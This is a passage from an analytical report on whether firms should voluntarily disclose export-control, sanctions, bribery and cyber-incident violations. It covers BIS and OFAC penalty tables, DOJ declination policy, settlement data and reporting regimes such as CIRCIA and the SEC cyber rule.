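### Choosing not to disclose

Until 2023, a firm that found a violation and didn't report it only lost the chance of a reduced fine. In an April 2023 memo, Axelrod announced that BIS would also count the failure to report against the firm, and the 2024 rule made this a separate aggravating factor. BIS can now raise the firm's fine, or bring a case where it would otherwise have sent a warning letter. Failing to report still isn't an offence in itself, unless some other law requires a report.

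BIS set no percentage for this factor, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but two details of the rule suggest that it could be large. First, BIS deleted a note saying that failure to disclose doesn't count as concealment. Concealment is part of the wilfulness factor, which weighs heavily in deciding whether a case is egregious. Second, the rule gives "substantial weight" in that decision to Factor D, which it describes as the firm's individual characteristics, even though the same rule reassigned the letter D to failure to disclose. This looks like a drafting slip, but a BIS lawyer could use it to argue that failure to disclose deserves substantial weight. If failure to disclose does move a case into the egregious row, the ceiling doubles.

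The factor applies only to firms that have found their violation, which gives firms more reason not to look. BIS counters this in two ways. A firm that should have known about its violation is also in a worse position, and a compliance programme that uncovers a problem and leads to a disclosure counts in the firm's favour. These measures probably discourage firms from avoiding obvious questions, but they have less effect on firms that never thought to ask.

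### How OFAC's table differs

OFAC also sorts cases by whether they are egregious and whether the firm disclosed them. In egregious cases the ceilings match those of BIS: half the statutory maximum with disclosure and all of it without. In ordinary cases OFAC still has caps like the ones BIS dropped. In 2025 the caps under most sanctions programmes were about $189,000 for each disclosed violation and $378,000 for each undisclosed one. On a single $100 million sale, disclosure to OFAC would save about $189,000 in an ordinary case and up to $100 million in an egregious one. Most of the value of disclosure to a large seller therefore comes from the chance that OFAC will find the case egregious. OFAC's guidelines do not list a decision not to disclose as a separate factor.

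Many sales to prohibited users break both export-control and sanctions rules, so a firm can be penalized twice for the same sale. The agencies sometimes give credit for each other's penalties. BIS counted what Unicat Catalyst Technologies paid OFAC for sales to Iran towards the $391,183 fine it imposed on the company. It also suspended about $3.6 million of Bosch's fine to match the profit that Bosch gave up to the Justice Department. Such credits lower the cost of reporting, but a firm can't be sure of getting one when it sends the first notice.

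### What firms have paid

The following settlements all concern Russia or Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

| Firm | Value of sales | Fine | Fine as share of value | Did the firm disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% | Yes |
| Integra | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 49% | Yes |
| Andritz | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | 50% | Yes |
| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | Yes |
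| Exyte | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% | Yes |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | BIS mentions no disclosure |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 210% | BIS mentions no disclosure |

Four of the five firms that disclosed violations paid about half the value of the sales involved. Half is meant to be the most that the base penalty can reach in an ordinary disclosed case, yet these firms paid that much even though they had also cooperated or improved their compliance. Andritz, which sent refiner plates to Russia, had invested in its compliance programme, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but its fine was still exactly half. BIS seems to have given these firms the discount for disclosure and very little for anything else. Integra did better only because it couldn't afford the whole fine, so BIS suspended $1.5 million of it.

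GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, is the outlier. It made 74 shipments of silicon wafers to a restricted Chinese company, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm. Its screening system had missed the company because of a data-entry error. Exyte's 13 transfers involved flowmeters, voltage protectors and similar equipment, too ordinary to appear on BIS's list of controlled technologies. Exyte's penalty was three times as large as GlobalFoundries', although its sales were a sixth of the size.

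One explanation is that Exyte's staff knew the equipment was for SMIC, while GlobalFoundries' system had failed to flag the buyer. BIS also blamed Exyte's inadequate compliance controls. Another explanation is timing, since BIS fined GlobalFoundries in October 2024, under the Biden administration, and Exyte under the next administration. Both explanations fit, and two cases aren't enough to tell how much each one mattered. Exyte's fine was a little more than half the transaction value, so BIS must have either raised it for aggravating factors or treated the case as egregious.

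Applied Materials and Cadence paid about four times the rate of the firms that disclosed. BIS (2026) said that Applied Materials' fine was the maximum the law allows and that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments had left the company. Disclosure doesn't explain the whole difference, because their conduct was also worse. BIS concluded that Applied Materials had tried to get round the licence requirement, and it described Cadence's customer as critical to the modernization of China's nuclear weapons.

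In April 2023, Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, paid BIS's largest fine, $300 million, for doing business with Huawei. Fenwick, a law firm, uses the case to illustrate the danger for companies that wrongly believe American law doesn't apply to their sales. Discounts for disclosure can't do much in such cases, because a company that thinks its sales are lawful sees nothing to disclose.

Reporting a violation can help a firm that a buyer has deceived avoid prosecution. Buyers pretended to order chemicals from MilliporeSigma, a laboratory supplier, for a Florida university laboratory and sent them to China, with help from one of the company's own salesmen. MilliporeSigma reported the scheme, and in May 2024 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the company. That decision mattered more to MilliporeSigma than halving a civil fine would have, because the salesman's involvement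 could have made the company criminally liable.

TSMC's position is less clear. It notified the Commerce Department only after TechInsights had warned it, and credit for disclosure depends on whether the government already knew. Suppose the sales to Sophgo totaled $500 million, which would allow the $1 billion fine Reuters' sources mentioned. The maximum fine would then be $250 million if BIS accepted that the notice was a disclosure and that the case was not egregious. It would be $500 million if BIS accepted only one of these, and $1 billion if it accepted neither. Whether the case is egregious depends partly on how much TSMC could have known about its customer, which it and Heim dispute.

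### The complaint that disclosing firms get fined anyway

Exyte paid a penalty of more than half the value of the transfers even though, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out, it had reported them itself, they involved only low-level items, and local distributors had made them. The law firm suggests that if BIS keeps penalizing companies that come forward, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally.

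BIS says that disclosure benefits companies and that those that disclose are rarely fined. David Peters, its head of enforcement, called the Bosch settlement "an example of the benefits of voluntary self-disclosure". In the 2024 rule, BIS said it prefers penalties without fines when the sale was small and there were few aggravating factors. Its officials have long stressed that nearly all disclosures end with a warning letter or no action, and Troutman Pepper Locke agrees that this has been true in the past.

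Published settlements can't resolve the argument, because they include only the cases that BIS thought worth a fine. In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and sent 455 warning letters, but did not say how many of either began with a disclosure. The reassurance may not extend to firms whose products reached a prohibited user. If most disclosures end without a fine, that may be because many concern paperwork. Every disclosed case in the table involved an Entity List company or Russia, and BIS has continued to issue fines in such cases. It fined TE Connectivity, a maker of electronic components, $5.8 million after the company disclosed exports of what BIS called low-level items to parties tied to Chinese military electronics programmes. In February 2026 the thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR paid $1 million for 19 violations it had disclosed (Crowell & Moring,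 2026).

The complaint is therefore partly justified for the firms that matter most here. A firm in Exyte's position should expect to pay about half the value of the sales if it reports. That is still less than it would pay if caught, but a firm that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being caught has little reason to report unless it fears the penalty for not reporting.

### Enforcement in 2026

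BIS's combined civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's (2026) testimony to Congress, reports that by mid-July 2026 BIS had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. A few large cases account for most of the increase. Cadence's fine made up 88% of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025, and Applied Materials' fine was more than double that total. An exporter with a modest violation can't infer from these sums that BIS is more likely to find it.

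Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for money to expand from 299 positions to 669. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that BIS has also lost nearly all of its most experienced senior people. Until the new staff arrive, a firm that stays silent may be less likely to be caught, though it would face a larger fine if it were.

BIS has meanwhile done less to explain the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that government training and outreach had slowed as penalties rose. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise describes BIS as stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. This could reduce disclosure, because firms can't report violations they don't know about. Exyte and Integra, for example, broke rules they didn't know applied to them.

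Congress may raise the maximum fine. Peters argued in February that the current maximum was too low to deter anyone, and contrasted it with the arms-export law, which allows about $1.2 million per transaction. A $1.2 million maximum would matter mainly for sales worth less than $600,000, since the fine for a larger sale can already be twice its value. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 to advance a bill that would increase the penalties, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). Under BIS's present table, a higher maximum would raise the ceiling only for egregious cases, whether or not the firm disclosed, and would not affect cases like Bosch's.

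### Checking who rents the chips

The interim rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, extends these duties from selling chips to renting them out. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The customer checks required by BIS also cover indirect owners. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

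"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing speed, which is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's computing over several connected sites. The limit also applies if the use changes later, so an operator that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it gives a Chinese customer that much computing power.

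This licence requirement depends on knowledge, unlike the strict liability that covers an ordinary sale to a company on the Entity List. An operator that made proper checks but was deceived by a front company has not violated it. An operator that noticed shared directors or a Chinese billing address and went ahead probably has, because awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. The rule requires operators to check, so they cannot choose to stay ignorant, but the checks also create records that could be used against them.

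For data centres that already serve such customers, the rule almost compels disclosure. They must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions, and to apply, an operator has to tell BIS whom it has been serving. The incentive is continued access to American chips rather than a reduced fine, and for most data centres that access is worth more than any fine they are likely to pay.

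The weak point is the rule's treatment of past conduct. The rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster describes those assertions as contestable. An operator that applies for a licence might therefore give BIS evidence of conduct that the operator considered lawful but BIS considers a violation. A promise not to use licence applications against the operators that file them would remove much of that risk. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

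## Reporting bribery to prosecutors

When the Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch, it applied terms it had developed in foreign bribery cases. Since 2016, it has had a published policy of offering leniency to firms that confess to foreign bribery.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 makes it a crime for American companies, foreign companies that are listed or act in the United States, and people working for them to bribe foreign officials in order to win or keep business. It also requires listed companies to keep accurate accounts, so a listed company that records a bribe as a consulting fee violates both rules.

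Bribery cases are relevant here because, since March 2026, a single policy has covered companies that report bribery, export-control crimes, or sanctions crimes. The bribery cases have the longest record, although a bribed official isn't a prohibited user.

### How the reward grew

In April 2016 the Justice Department's FCPA unit started a pilot programme for companies that disclosed bribery, cooperated with prosecutors and fixed the weaknesses that had allowed it. Such a company could get up to half off the lowest fine in the federal sentencing guidelines range, and prosecutors would consider not charging it. In November 2017 the department made the programme permanent and told prosecutors to presume that such a company should not be charged. It extended the policy to the whole Criminal Division in 2018, according to the department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement*.

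Later revisions changed the terms again. The percentages below are reductions from the low end of the guideline range. Every version also required the company to hand over its profit.

| Version | Company that disclosed, cooperated and made repairs | Company that only cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Declination possible, otherwise up to 50% off | Up to 25% off |
| November 2017 | Declination presumed, otherwise 50% off | Up to 25% off |
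| January 2023 | Declination presumed, otherwise 50–75% off | Up to 50% off |
| May 2025 | Declination promised, otherwise 75% off | Up to 50% off |
| March 2026 | Declination promised, otherwise 50–75% off | Up to 50% off |

The maximum discount for companies that cooperate only after prosecutors find them has doubled since 2016, which cancels part of the extra reward for confessing.

The law firm Covington observed in *DOJ's Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023) that prosecutors still had considerable discretion. The May 2025 revision removed some of it by committing the Criminal Division to decline prosecution whenever a company met the conditions and there were no aggravating circumstances.

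Other parts of the department had meanwhile written their own policies on the orders of Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general. Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* calls the result coordinated but fragmented. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan published another policy on 24 February 2026. On 10 March, the department replaced them all with a single policy for every corporate crime except antitrust offences, which have had a separate leniency programme for more than 30 years.

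On 30 March the National Security Division confirmed that the new policy applied to export-control and sanctions crimes. Its earlier policy had presumed a non-prosecution agreement, a contract in which prosecutors promise not to charge a company that meets certain conditions. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control And Sanctions* (2026) explains that a qualifying company can now expect a declination instead. The division had already declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma in 2024, but its policy didn't promise a declination.

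### The tests for a declination

A company first has to show that its report was voluntary. It must report in good faith to a part of the Justice Department that prosecutes crimes, before the department knows about the misconduct and before there is an imminent threat of exposure. It must also not already have a duty to tell the department, as it would if it had promised in an earlier settlement to report any new bribes.

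According to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, reporting only to a regulator such as BIS generally doesn't count as self-reporting, though prosecutors can make an exception if the company reported in good faith.

The company must also report within a "reasonably prompt" time after learning of the misconduct. The May 2025 version of the Justice Department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* sets no number of days and requires the company to prove that it was prompt. Like Bosch, the French medical device maker Balt met this requirement. It reported bribes paid to a hospital doctor before it had finished its internal investigation.

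Extreme Networks' case shows the danger of waiting for certainty before reporting. A whistleblower told the company about parts of the Russian scheme in April 2022, and it investigated with outside lawyers. Several months later it received further allegations and reopened the investigation, which was still under way when a journalist called in October. By then exposure was imminent, so the company's report came too late.

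A company can't see the department's files, so it may fail the test because of a tip it doesn't know about. Previously, a company often waited until the end of the investigation to learn whether its report counted, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Prosecutors must now tell the company as soon as practicable.

To cooperate fully, a company must disclose all the relevant non-privileged facts it knows and identify everyone involved, however senior. Under the 2025 version, this included giving regular updates, handing over documents held abroad and making employees available for interviews. The 2026 version replaces that list with a more general duty. Cooperation can be burdensome even when the violation is small. Extreme produced nearly 400,000 documents about sales worth less than $500,000.

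Prosecutors can also ask a company to postpone its interviews to avoid alerting suspects. Céline Guillet, a French prosecutor on the Balt case, said her office had asked the company to stop its internal investigation, and that surprise let investigators collect data that someone would otherwise have erased. Prosecutors lose this advantage when a company finishes its investigation before reporting.

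Managers have most reason to dislike the condition that the company name individuals, because a declination protects only the company. Prosecutors indicted a former executive of Balt's American subsidiary and a Belgian consultant two weeks before they closed the case against Balt. Both face up to 20 years in prison on each money-laundering charge. Cases against individuals can also continue long after the company settles. BizJet, an aircraft-maintenance company, settled a bribery case in 2012, and its former sales manager Jald Jensen pleaded guilty in October 2026, after his arrest in Panama, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

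Remediation requires the company to find out why the misconduct happened, fix the cause, discipline the people responsible and their supervisors, and run an effective compliance programme. It must also keep its business records, including messages on personal phones and in apps that delete them automatically.

Finally, prosecutors look for aggravating circumstances, including a serious offence, misconduct throughout the company, severe harm and a record of similar crimes. The 2025 version counted criminal cases from the previous five years. According to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the 2026 version also lets prosecutors count older cases if the misconduct was similar.

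The involvement of senior executives no longer counts as an aggravating circumstance. This matters to a company deciding whether to report early, because it may not yet know how high the misconduct went. Even when there are aggravating circumstances, prosecutors may decline the case after weighing them against the company's disclosure, cooperation and remediation.

### When a whistleblower reports first

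In 2024 the Criminal Division began a pilot programme that pays people for information about certain corporate crimes. This created a problem for its disclosure policy, because an employee who went to the department first could leave the employer with no benefit from reporting later. The division therefore added an exception under which a company can still qualify for a declination if a whistleblower complains both to the company and to the department, even if the department heard first.

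The company has 120 days to report, counted from the day it receives the internal complaint. Since March 2026 that has been the outer limit, and the company must report as soon as reasonably practicable within it. Suppose an employee complains to the company on 1 March and to the department on 10 March. The company's deadline is 29 June, but if it had the main facts by mid-April and did nothing, prosecutors could refuse the exception.

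The rule gives the company a reason to take internal complaints seriously, since each may start a reporting deadline. It also limits the damage when an employee has made a tip the company doesn't know about. It might not have protected Extreme, which reported about six months after the first complaint, although that complaint covered only some of what had happened.

### Three outcomes

A company that meets every condition gets a declination. It pays no fine, but it must give up its profit from the bribery and compensate any victims, and the department publishes the decision.

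In a "near miss" case, a company reported in good faith, cooperated and fixed the problems, but its report didn't count as voluntary or there were aggravating circumstances. Prosecutors then offer a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years and a fine 50–75% below the low end of the guideline range. They don't impose a monitor, an outside expert whom the company must pay to check its compliance. Companies with particularly egregious or multiple aggravating circumstances don't qualify.

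In all other cases, prosecutors decide the kind of resolution and whether to require a monitor, and they can reduce the fine by at most 50%.

Suppose a company made a $10 million profit from a contract it won by bribery, and the guidelines recommend a fine of $20 million to $40 million.

| Outcome | Fine | Profit given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declination | None | $10 million | $10 million |
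| Near miss | $5–10 million | $10 million | $15–20 million |
| Caught, then cooperates and gets the full 50% off | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Caught, no discount | $20–40 million | $10 million | $30–50 million |

If the company expects to cooperate and get the full discount if caught, the expected cost of silence is $20 million times the probability of detection. Reporting costs $10 million for certain, so it is cheaper only if that probability is above 50%. If the company would pay the maximum fine if caught, the threshold falls to 20%. In the earlier example, waiving the fine lowered the threshold to 10%, but that example left out the profit, which a company always gives up if it reports and otherwise loses only if caught.

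A company may also fear that its report will be a near miss. If the report falls short because the department already knew about the crime, the company has lost little, since silence would not have kept it secret. The risk is greater if the company took too long to report or there were aggravating circumstances, because it then pays more than it expected for a crime that might have stayed hidden.

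The near-miss discount became less certain in 2026. With a flat 75% off, the company in the example would have paid $15 million. It may now get only 50% off and pay $20 million, as much as a company that cooperated after getting caught. In that case, the main benefit of reporting is the promise of no charges and no monitor, which can still be valuable because a criminal conviction may shut a company out of government contracts.

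Extreme received the first near-miss agreement in October 2026. It paid a criminal fine of $487,861 and forfeited the same amount. The agreement lasts three years, although the policy calls for less than three. OFAC's civil penalty for the same conduct was $1,529,685, about three times the criminal fine. Together, the three payments came to roughly five times the value of the sales.

### What companies have paid

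Liberty Mutual, an American insurer, received a declination, a decision not to prosecute, in a 2025 bribery case. Its Indian subsidiary had paid about $1.47 million to officials at six state-owned banks that referred customers to it, and some employees disguised the payments as marketing expenses, according to A&O Shearman's *First DOJ Declination For FCPA Violations Since Renewed Enforcement Guidelines*. In March 2026, Balt received the first declination under the Justice Department's department-wide policy.

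The telecoms company Millicom and the agricultural company Scoular got no credit for disclosure. Both signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the company meets the terms. Millicom's Guatemalan subsidiary had paid monthly cash bribes to members of Congress, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces First FCPA Corporate Resolution of Second Trump Administration*. Scoular had paid customs brokers to bribe Mexican officials so that its trains could avoid border inspections.

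| Company | Credit for disclosure? | Profit or savings | Total paid | Total as a multiple of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Mutual | Yes | $4.7 million | $4.7 million | 1.0 |
| Balt | Yes | €2.1 million | €2.9 million | 1.4 |
| Scoular | No | $6.5 million | $10.2 million | 1.6 |
| Millicom | No | $58.2 million | $118.2 million | 2.0 |

(Millicom's profit here is the amount it forfeited.)

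Balt's figure includes the roughly $1.2 million it gave up to the Justice Department and a French fine of €1.77 million. Millicom's $60 million fine was 50% below the low end of its guideline range, so the low end was $120 million, about twice the profit, as in the example above. A declination would have saved Millicom the entire fine.

Declinations like these are rare. According to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update*, the Criminal Division's Fraud Section announced three under its policy in 2025, and the yearly number of declinations in which companies gave up their profits has been fairly constant for four years. The larger rewards of 2023 and 2025 have not yet visibly increased that number.

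### Do companies that disclose pay less?

Older studies found less benefit from disclosing than the four cases suggest. *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (Choi and Davis, 2014) analysed American bribery cases that ended between 2004 and 2011. It found that penalties were higher when the bribes and profits were larger, but found little sign that companies paid less because they had disclosed.

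The study probably underestimates the reward for disclosure, because a company that confessed and escaped punishment doesn't appear in data on penalties. Its cases also ended before the department put a figure on the discount. The result still gives companies a reason to distrust general promises of credit, the kind they had before 2016.

In *Foreign Bribery: Incentives and Enforcement* (2017), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied bribery cases that American authorities had brought against listed companies since the late 1970s. They estimated that a company that paid bribes had a 6.4% chance of facing enforcement. Making bribery unprofitable on average would have required penalties about nine times as large or about a 58% chance of getting caught.

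Share prices fell when the cases came to light, but for companies charged only with bribery the loss was modest and roughly in line with fines and legal costs. Companies that prosecutors or the SEC also accused of financial fraud lost far more.

At a 6.4% detection probability, the company in the example would expect silence to cost between $1.3 million and $3.2 million, while a declination would cost it $10 million. Based on these figures alone, hardly any company would report bribery. But the 6.4% estimate covers all companies that pay bribes, including those whose managers never found out. A company that has already investigated faces a higher probability of detection, perhaps several times 6.4%, though reaching 50% would take nearly eight times that rate.

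### Prosecutors in other countries

A Justice Department declination doesn't bind any other authority. The American case against Balt concerned only the French doctor, because he worked at a state hospital and so counted as a foreign official. French law also covers bribery in the private sector, so the French case included payments to a doctor at a private Belgian hospital. The French prosecutors imposed a punitive sum of €816,145 on Balt, about 40% of its profit, although the Americans had closed their case without a fine.

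Still, the prosecutors coordinated. The French deducted the €1,168,861 that Balt had given up in the United States. The Americans imposed no monitor because the French anti-corruption agency would supervise Balt's compliance for three years, at a cost to Balt of up to €700,000. DLA Piper's *US–French coordination in anti-corruption enforcement* (2026) says this worked because Balt disclosed to both authorities on the same day in May 2023. If Balt had gone to the French first and to the Americans months later, its American report might have been too late.

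The department responds to this objection by crediting payments made abroad, under a policy it published in June 2025. The credit keeps a company from giving up the same profit twice, but it can't remove another country's fine. An American declination therefore removes a smaller share of the total cost when a bribery scheme touched more countries. Other governments may start offering companies more for reporting. French prosecutors have for the first time explicitly treated voluntary disclosure as a reason to lower a corporate penalty, and Britain is considering new incentives for reporting suspected bribery.

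### Rewards that are hard to verify

In *What the Enforcement Record Says About ‘Timely’ Disclosure*, Gaskin (2026) examined nearly two dozen enforcement actions. In nine of them the company received credit for timely disclosure, but only two specified a measurable period between discovery and report. In several others, a whistleblower, the press or another investigation had effectively exposed the misconduct before the company acted. Companies can therefore get credit for late reports, so the published cases are a poor guide to when a report is too late.

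*Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*, from the law firm Steptoe, argues that the department's policy covers the benefits of disclosure but not its costs, and that it gives an incomplete picture of how likely the government was to find the misconduct anyway. That likelihood varies a lot between bribery, fraud against the government and national-security crimes. The objection is sound, because the result of the worked example depends almost entirely on this probability. It matters less for a company's own lawyers, who can estimate the probability themselves, than for anyone who takes the promise of no fine to mean that disclosure costs almost nothing.

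The department has responded mainly by being more open. Prosecutors must now explain in each settlement why the company received the cooperation credit it did, and declinations must be public. When the Justice Department announced Balt's declination, it listed seven reasons, including that the company had disciplined staff and agreed to the French settlement. Over time this openness should make the reward easier to predict, but Venable points out that the published details may also attract close attention in related civil lawsuits.

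### The 2025 pause

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days while the department reviewed its existing investigations and wrote new guidelines (Drew, Segall and Sawyer 2026). The June guidelines gave priority to bribery that involved cartels, harmed identifiable American companies or threatened national security.

In 2025 the Justice Department brought seven FCPA actions, only two of them against companies, and issued one declination. It had averaged more than 40 actions a year during Trump's first term. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* calls the 2025 level of announced activity the lowest since the firm began counting in 2010. In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) argues that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American anti-corruption enforcement.

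If the company in the worked example put its chance of getting caught at 60% before 2025 and puts it at 30% now, it would switch from reporting to keeping quiet, even though the reward for reporting has grown.

According to Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA*, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told a conference in December 2025 that enforcement "is not slowing down" but would concentrate on conduct that matters to Americans. The 2025 figures show that enforcement had slowed. The department has had cases since then, and Scoular's in July 2026 fits the new priorities because some of the bribes reached people who helped operate a cartel, although the company didn't know it.

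DLA Piper thinks the risk of detection has not changed, though its source may be changing. Foreign prosecutors can pass evidence to their American counterparts, and whistleblowers still have a financial reason to come forward. The firm's view is plausible for a company with business in Europe, but less so for one whose bribes would interest only American prosecutors.

A company also has to consider enforcement after the current administration. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, and they can get more time to collect evidence abroad or if the company agrees to an extension. Scoular paid in 2026 over bribes made between 2013 and 2019. A company that found a bribe in 2025 could expect some risk of prosecution to remain after the pause.

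It is too early to know how companies have reacted. Balt reported in May 2023 and Extreme in October 2022, so neither disclosure shows that a company would still come forward after the pause. DLA Piper doubts that the department would open a case like Balt's today, because bribes from a French company to doctors in France and Belgium don't clearly match any of the June 2025 priorities.

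## Reporting a cyber intrusion or an exploited product

Prosecutors could reward Balt for confessing by dropping the case against it. A cyberattack victim usually faces no fine that reporting could reduce, so the drawbacks of reporting are reason enough to keep quiet.

Legislators can change that in two ways. They can reduce the legal risk of reporting by promising that regulators and plaintiffs won't be able to use the report, or they can require the report and penalize companies that don't file it. Four legal channels use these methods in different proportions.

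| Channel | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (US, 2015) | Nothing, because sharing is voluntary | None | Other companies or the government | Due to expire on 11 December |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA (US, 2022) | A substantial attack on a critical-infrastructure operator, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an attack, 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | Final rule under White House review |
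| SEC disclosure rule (US, 2023) | An attack that matters to a listed company's investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public | Companies began filing in December 2023 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, 2024) | An exploited flaw in the company's own product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 |

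### Protected sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (here "the 2015 Act", to avoid confusion with the agency CISA) covers "cyber threat indicators", technical details that help others recognise an attack, such as the address of a server that controls malware or the flaw that the attackers used. Before sharing them, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

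In return, nobody can sue the company for sharing information, as long as it followed the Act. For most reports to the government, that means using the Department of Homeland Security's channel. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. Officials can't release the shared information in response to public-records requests, and regulators can't use it to take action against the company's lawful activities. But regulators can use it to write security rules, and prosecutors can use it against some serious crimes, including identity theft and espionage.

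The immunity covers sharing information but does not stop suits over the breach itself. If a hospital shares the details of an attack, its patients can still sue it for having weak passwords and demand its records as evidence. The Act protects descriptions of attacks, so it would do little for a manufacturer that wanted to tell the government that an ordinary customer was a front company.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, which ended in September 2025, and has since passed only short extensions. The Act has lapsed a handful of times in two years (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, won't agree to a long renewal without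 a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act only until 19 March.

The Act still protects whatever a company shared while the law was in force. A company that shares during a lapse has no such assurance, so its lawyers have to confirm that the Act is in force before its engineers send anything. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary system, because the protection is the main thing the government can offer.

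### Compulsory reports to CISA

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 after two attacks showed how little the government learned from voluntary reports, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and a ransomware attack had led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline.

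CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. It missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report attacks to CISA.

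Other organisations can report voluntarily and ask CISA to treat the report as protected critical infrastructure information. Under a 2002 law, officials can't release such information to the public, and neither they nor private plaintiffs can use it directly in a civil case without the company's consent.

CIRCIA offers the strongest protection of the four channels. Regulators can't act against a company using information they obtained solely through its report to CISA, and nobody can sue the company for filing. Courts can't admit the report, or any draft the company wrote solely to prepare it, as evidence. The public can't get the report through a records request.

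Arlen and Kraakman doubted that this kind of use restriction could work. Their doubt applies here because the word "solely" lets a regulator act on the same facts if it reads them in a newspaper, and a regulator that has seen the report knows what to look for. Plaintiffs can still demand the company's logs, emails and any investigation report that it wrote for another purpose. Even so, the promise is easier to believe when the reporting company is a victim.

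Congress set no fine for failing to report. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it asks for information, and after 72 hours without an adequate answer it can issue a subpoena. The Justice Department can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and a company that defies the court is in contempt. Information that CISA obtains by subpoena loses the use restriction, so CISA can pass it to prosecutors or regulators. This loss is the main penalty for not reporting, and it gives a company with embarrassing facts a good reason to report before CISA asks.

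The organisation that suffers the attack has the duty to report it. If hackers enter a power company's network through a flaw in its firewall, the power company has to report the attack, but the firewall's maker doesn't unless the hackers also got into the maker's own systems.

### Public filings to investors

The SEC requires a listed company to tell investors about a material cyberattack, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision. The filing describes the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would help the attackers. The attorney general can postpone publication, at first for up to 30 days, if it would seriously endanger national security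 or public safety.

The rule gives companies almost no protection because its purpose is publication, and regulators, customers and plaintiffs' lawyers can all read and use the filing. A company that files late doesn't face a fraud claim under the SEC's main antifraud rule for that reason alone, and it doesn't lose its right to use a simplified form when it sells securities.

A company can also be penalized for saying too little. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, and three other companies about $1 million each, for misleading investors about intrusions linked to the SolarWinds attack. All four made their statements before the new rule applied.

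A disclosure duty can also give extortionists another threat. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's attack. The SEC's disclosure rule wasn't yet in force, so the complaint had no legal basis. Five banking associations raised the problem of extortion in May 2025 when they petitioned the SEC to withdraw the requirement.

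Like CIRCIA, the rule concerns attacks on systems that the company owns or uses. A manufacturer whose product lets hackers into other people's networks does not have to report under this rule unless its own systems are also affected, although it may have to tell investors about the problem for other reasons.

### The European duty to report exploited products

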